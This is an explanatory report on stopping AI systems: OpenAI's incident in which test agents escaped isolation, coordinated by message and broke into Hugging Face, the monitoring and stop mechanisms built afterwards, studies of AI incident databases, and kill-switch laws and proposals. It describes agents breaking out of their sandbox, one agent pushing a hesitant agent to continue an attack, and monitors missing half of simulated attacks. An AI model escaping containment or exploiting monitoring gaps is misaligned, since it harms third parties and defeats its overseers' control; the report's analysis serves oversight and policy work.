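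Some disruption remained after the restart because the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, so a false alarm usually gives the user a worse answer instead of none.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. Their draft has four criteria: how much capability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first. A shared scale could provide a threshold for future stops, provided that governments accept it and somebody can score a new bypass within hours.

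Perez notes that OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. A delay costs the company sales, but customers don't lose a tool they have already built into their work.

### Warnings that did not stop a run

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 began with an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The run continued for weeks after the first warning, even though stopping a test harms no customers. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet exchanged messages and went online. They eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

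The first signs appeared in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message system and reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The tests then resumed.

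According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading that response did not know how significant the earlier observations were. They repaired a broken service without realising that agents were escaping their isolation. By 8 July the agents had internet access again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted the company as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

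OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the June alert and almost eight weeks after the first observation. Technical delays in carrying out a stop hardly mattered, because for most of that time nobody had decided to stop anything. Halting the test on 27 June would have somewhat delayed OpenAI in learning how capable its models were.

OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested this after learning what the agents had done, so the result probably overstates how well the software would catch an unfamiliar failure. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run in June.

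OpenAI also had a written rule for stopping. In its Preparedness Framework, a published safety policy, the company says it will halt further development of a model that reaches "critical" risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, several experts argue that the July models met the definition of "critical". One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the wording left room for dispute, because it requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". A halt rule with such an unclear threshold cannot work like a circuit breaker, because development can continue while people argue about whether a model has reached the threshold.

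### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

After the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company says the delays were great but has not given a figure for their cost.

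In the new monitoring, simple classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

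Under this rule, staff need a reason to let a suspicious run continue, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. Sakharov proposed a similar rule for safety equipment, a continuous permission that lapses when the state of the protection is uncertain. But the permission in OpenAI's August rule did not lapse by itself. Some press reports said that a run stops after 30 minutes, while OpenAI said only that it expected staff to pause it.

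On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's disclosures. The run still lasted about two and a half hours, as stated in the title of Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

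OpenAI therefore took more than two hours to decide and act. If the alert was in the most serious category, as internet access from an isolated system presumably should be, the August rule would have required staff to pause the run about 45 minutes after the agent began to misbehave. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. A quicker stop would have shortened the agent's time online, but OpenAI would still have had to find and close the gap before resuming.

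### Thirty-five seconds to stop the output

OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt any model in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and that it also ends if the control system fails. The stop acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. 日本時事新聞 explains that the delay arises because those computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

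To compare these times with an agent's speed, suppose each agent takes one action every two seconds, about as fast as the assistant in the Airlock tests answered requests. The last column is for 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages in the July incident.

| Time until the stop | Actions by one agent | Actions by 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 4,500 | 5.4 million |
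| 30 minutes | 900 | 1.1 million |
| 35 seconds | about 17 | 21,000 |

An agent that thinks for a minute between actions would take only 30 actions in half an hour. In July the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages, according to figures that Perez cites. If they sent them all between 8 and 19 July, they averaged about four a minute, or 130 in half an hour, besides anything else they did. One agent stopped because it doubted that an attack was allowed, and another told it to proceed and set a six-minute deadline. A person who took the full half hour to review an alert would have missed that exchange.

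A stop that took half an hour would have been fast enough for the July incident as a whole, since three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the break-in. Even 35 seconds is too slow for a single destructive command, like the one at Replit. The 35-second stop is most useful against faults that do their damage over minutes.

The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or program decides to stop the model. If detection takes 15 minutes and staff use their full half hour, those 35 seconds make up about 1 percent of the response time. Removing the human decision would save far more time than speeding up the shutdown, and OpenAI has now removed that decision for one kind of failure. If monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work and calls the security staff.

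Automatic stopping suits training runs because engineers can usually resume from a saved copy and lose only some computing time. It would suit Fable 5's customers much less. Even in training, the value of an automatic stop depends on how often the monitor is wrong, and OpenAI has not said how many of its alerts are false.

A 35-second stop also depends on a monitor detecting the failure, and monitors miss some. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic staged 40 simulated attacks and ran its monitoring on each of them ten times. The monitoring caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half in all ten. Anthropic had designed the attacks to be difficult, so ordinary failures may be easier to spot.

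Stopping a model's output may leave its work running. A program the agent started earlier can continue, and a stolen password still works. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a kill switch that blocks the credentials an agent uses. An operator can apply it to one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. An operator would want to be able to both block credentials and stop the model, because the two address different problems, though neither undoes changes the agent has already made.

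OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors. If monitored inference made up half of the company's research computing, monitoring would add about a tenth to the total. Unlike a training pause, monitoring uses extra computing even on days when nothing goes wrong.

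### What capable agents added

Much of the damage in these cases did not require unusual AI ability. An ordinary script with the wrong address could have deleted Lemkin's database, and separate databases would have protected against that too. OpenAI ran a risky test without its usual monitoring, and one team's warning did not affect how another team responded. Companies made similar mistakes long before they had AI agents. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails, and Citigroup's traders had learned to dismiss a warning window.

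In the July incident, the agents found new weaknesses within days of staff closing the known ones, whereas a faulty script would have kept trying the old route and failed. Blocking one route is therefore weak evidence that a capable agent cannot get out. This is a good reason for OpenAI's current practice of having its strongest models continually attack the company's barriers.

The agents also shared methods with one another. Of the roughly 1,200 that exchanged messages, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, whereas in a test of isolated agents, a fault in one should affect only that agent. Stopping only the agent that set off an alarm would have left the others with everything it had shared.

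The agents were trying to pass their test, and nothing they did required a wish to escape or do harm. Many of them had impossible or nearly impossible tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents became more willing to break rules as they spent more effort on a task.

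A cap on effort would probably have ended many of these runs before they had any consequences. It would also have cut off some tasks that a model might have solved with more time, and the test was partly meant to find such tasks. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken or impossible task and stop. That would be useful in ordinary work too, because an agent that keeps working on a hopeless problem wastes money even when it breaks no rules.

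The agents' behaviour depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up. When the company later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, attempts to compromise the infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, also during cybersecurity tests. In such tests a company asks an agent to break into something, often with weaker safeguards than customers get. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what capable agents can do when a stop fails, but much weaker evidence of how often an agent that handles invoices or writes code would need one.

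## What incident records and laws show about stopping AI

Investigators reconstructed OpenAI's July incident almost day by day, but for most AI failures the only records are a few news reports. Two 2026 studies reviewed hundreds of these reports in public databases, one to find what stopped each system and the other to find how people lost control of it.

### How often anything stopped the system

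Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using a fixed set of questions. Perez resolved their disagreements personally or by rules set in advance, and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, while something did in the other 241. Perez's count of stops excludes apologies, lawsuits, later patches and withdrawals after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but nothing stopped the robot at the time.

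| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a halt | 58 |
| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Many of these stops were decisions to halt a whole product. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. These cases provide little evidence of how well an automatic halt works within seconds.

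Like the enforcement cases against trading firms, the database leaves out most failures that were stopped without anyone noticing. Suppose 10,000 AI systems go wrong and built-in cut-offs stop 9,000 of them unnoticed. The other 1,000 failures enter the database, and something stops 200 of them. A researcher would find a stop in 20 percent of the recorded incidents, although 92 percent of all the failures were stopped. Perez acknowledges this bias. The 80 percent figure describes the recorded harms and doesn't measure how often kill switches fail.

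### Missing authority or missing technology

Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology. Courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. Turning it off would have been easy, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

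| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agents | 5 | 30 |

Overall, the authority to stop an AI system was missing four times as often as the technology to do so, but technology was usually what was missing in cases of physical harm and cases involving agents. Perez defines an agent as any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. The 30 agents that lacked stopping technology included 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so there is very little evidence about agents that write code or handle invoices.

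The overall ratio depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because the law imposed no adequate duty to remove them. But platforms also lack reliable technology to screen such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably have counted many of them as cases of missing technology. To test the rule, Perez recoded the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement, and the share counted as missing authority fell from 80 to 68 percent.

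That test covers only a small part of the rule's influence. The rule appears in both models' reasons for 249 of the 506 cases classified as missing authority. Reclassifying all 249 as missing technology would leave 257 cases of missing authority and 375 of missing technology. This probably overcorrects, since the models might have classified some of them the same way without the rule. Still, the claim that authority is the main gap depends on how strong the argument for the rule is. The rule affects the counts for physical harm and agents much less, because deepfakes seldom fall into either group.

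The incidents were also hard to judge. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' answers matched in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop was feasible. Their answers often differed when a company could have switched off its own system but had no duty to do so. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents where the answers had matched, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the judgments on five.

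### Where people lost control

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 incidents from the same database and a second one, AIAAIC. It uses "agent" broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. It separates low autonomy, where a person takes part at each step, from high autonomy, where the system acts on its own between contacts with people. Four of its twelve kinds of failure concern what happens after an error, and one incident can involve several kinds.

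| What went wrong after the error | All 695 | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed before it did harm | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People noticed but had no time to act | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could repair the harm | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The largest difference is the time available to act. In one case, a programming agent doing a routine job for a company called PocketOS deleted the company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but could also delete live data.

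Stop commands can fail when they reach a system through the same channel as ordinary instructions, as happened to a director at Meta. She watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and ended the program directly. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. An emergency stop on a factory machine, by contrast, does not depend on the machine's own controls. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the system, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police who unplugged a speaker.

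Wang and colleagues warn that these counts do not show how common each failure is in use. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, and journalists choose which failures to report. The researchers also checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 incidents their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

The two studies share a database, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. Perez judged that a stop was possible in principle in all 1,213 incidents, whereas Wang and colleagues found 60 in which people had no time to intervene. Both can be right, because Perez considered what somebody could have built or ordered beforehand, while Wang and colleagues considered what people could do at the time. For example, nobody could have stopped the PocketOS deletion by hand, but the system's designers could have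 delayed deletions long enough for somebody to cancel them.

Neither study can show how often stops succeed or how quickly they work. Calculating a success rate, for instance, would require the number of successful attempts as well as the 42 failed ones. Wang and colleagues want databases to record how autonomous a system was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint and whether anyone could undo the result. If databases also recorded when the first warning came and when the system stopped, researchers could measure response times.

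### Seven laws among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, voluntary codes and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding provisions for stopping it. The table gives the main provision in each of the seven.

| Law | What triggers it | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous | The organisation using the system must suspend its use |
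| South Korea, informatization act | Imminent harm to life or body | Any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown |
| Vietnam, AI law | A serious incident | The company must fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies can require suspension |
| South Korea, AI act | A breach found by investigation | A minister can order the company to end the breach |
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content | The provider must stop producing it, and regulators can suspend the service |
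| China, human-like AI measures | A major security threat | The provider must limit or stop the service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the labelling of AI content | The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours |

Only the first three target a running system. The others apply to a service or a licence, so under California's law one customer can lose access to a model while everyone else keeps using it.

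Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these provisions that requires systems to be designed so that they can be stopped. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or credit decisions, must give the people overseeing it a "stop" button or a similar procedure. No public authority has the power to press that button. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general programming agent like Replit's would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for it.

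Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no response time, so a stop button that takes an hour to work might satisfy its wording. European trading rules, by contrast, require firms to be able to cancel their open orders immediately. The Act's other deadlines suit faulty products better than runaway processes. An authority that finds a risky system can give its operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and companies have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident.

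The duty to suspend a risky system depends on what the organisation using it knows. A bank that licenses a model usually cannot inspect it and relies on the developer's account of how it should behave. The bank therefore has much less information than the developer when judging whether the system is dangerous, and it can stop only its own use of the system.

The European Commission can separately require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But none of the seven laws specifies who may approve a restart or on what evidence. Anthropic and the US government had to settle this by negotiation after the Fable 5 withdrawal.

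### Proposals in Congress and California

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The best-known proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

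The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown command, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

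The power applies only after an incident has occurred, so it could limit further harm but not prevent the initial harm. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered OpenAI's July incident, in which agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system.

Feldgoise and colleagues point to two other proposals in Congress, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean. On 12 November, they still described all three as proposals.

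In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut down both the models and their training. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

On 18 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch. The recommendations were due by 16 November and were also to cover outside evaluation of models and wider reporting of incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order does not require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Jason Goldman, one of Newsom's advisers, counts whether a model can be reliably shut down among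 the hardest questions in the field (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

Another Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, came closer to a true circuit breaker, with a measurable trigger, an automatic halt and a separate decision to restart. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. This could have left a distressed person without a reply while they waited for the moderator. The bill did not become law. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none of those laws requires the operator to end a conversation.

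### From the chip to the network

A legal requirement to shut down an AI system still leaves open where to act. Feldgoise and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe several levels of intervention, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has its own owners, who may have no connection with the company that built the model. Each also offers narrow and broad options. For example, a network operator can block a single internet address or disconnect thousands. Perez's survey of six places where a halt could be applied shows why a halt at only one may not be enough.

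| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already sent still take effect |
| The agent's tools and accounts | Organisation using the agent | The agent retries or finds another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That organisation or a cloud company | Somebody or something restarts the program elsewhere |
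| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running, with commands already issued |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Existing controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Records may be lost, and completed actions remain |

None of the forty instruments covers the last two levels or the servers an agent runs on, and none provides for a stop at several levels at once. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever orders a stop has to know where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to confirm that it worked. Finding this out during an incident would slow the response, so operators and officials need much of it written down beforehand.

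In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the electricity to an AI system both quickly and lawfully. Officials would first have to find the computers, which is harder for a finished model than for one in training, because running a model takes far less computing and can happen at many smaller sites. Their legal authority to cut the power is also uncertain.

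Cutting a data center's grid power might not stop its computers. Data centers have backup power so that customers do not lose service when the grid fails, and in two recent events it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. This slack also protects them from a deliberate shutdown. An operator can turn off both supplies, but turning off the computers directly would be simpler.

Colgan and colleagues therefore treat cutting grid power as the last in a sequence of responses. The earlier steps are monitoring, cutting the system's network access and credentials, shutting down the model, having the data center's operator shut down the site, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. If the private companies refuse to act, a court order is the realistic route, and a power cut is "at best a weak backstop". Colgan and colleagues are considering an AI system that has escaped its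 operator's control, hidden its activity and defeated the earlier steps. In an ordinary failure, the owner usually wants the system stopped too, so officials should rarely need to cut the power.

### The case for and against mandated switches

Supporters of a mandate argue that companies must build a way to stop a system before anyone needs it. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an August interview that Congress should pass the Kill Switch Act this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Perez adds that authority and capacity are useless without each other, because an official's order achieves nothing if the company cannot carry it out, and a company's switch may go unused if nobody has a duty to press it. OpenAI's 35-second stop shows that at least one large company can build such a switch for its research models, and a legal requirement would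 keep competitors from gaining an advantage by not building one.

Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, notes the objection that a dependable switch may be impossible. This is convincing for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control copies on other people's computers. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can at least stop further output. The Kill Switch Act mostly covers companies that offer models as a service, so it addresses the easier case and largely leaves out downloadable models.

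A kill switch can also cause harm. If it accepts any plausible command, an attacker could use it to disable a model that thousands of businesses depend on. Perez therefore wants each command to carry proof of the sender's identity and authority, checked by equipment the AI system cannot alter. Even an authorized shutdown may be a mistake, and if the model is widely used, it would affect all its customers at once.

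An official should need less evidence to order a narrow stop than a broad one. Suppose a failure would do another 100 million dollars of damage if nobody intervened, and shutting down the whole model for a day would cost its customers 50 million. A shutdown that is sure to work is worthwhile only if the chance that the failure is real is above 50 percent. Suspending just the account involved might cost 50,000 dollars. Even if that worked only 80 percent of the time, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real failure were above one in 1,600.

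This is a good reason to require narrow stops as well as a complete shutdown. The Kill Switch Act does so, and asks the Secretary to consider slowing operation, disabling features and returning to an earlier version. A broad stop is still needed because officials may not know which account is responsible.

A mandate can also create false assurance, as Green argued about human oversight. A legal duty to have a kill switch would not have made OpenAI decide any sooner to stop its tests in July. A law could speed up such decisions by setting measurable triggers and requiring companies to rehearse their response. Current laws mostly let companies decide whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

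Some of Perez's proposals depend less on quick decisions. For certain actions, the law could require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a large transfer before settlement or keeping deleted data recoverable. Such a rule would have protected PocketOS. Because these delays would also hold up legitimate transfers, Perez would require them only where the possible harm justifies the wait, with exceptions for emergencies.

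Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. Keeping staff and equipment ready would be expensive, but it would make a shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to justify. In the example above, if these preparations cut the harm to customers from 50 million dollars to 25 million, officials could reasonably shut the model down when there was a one-in-four chance that the failure was real.
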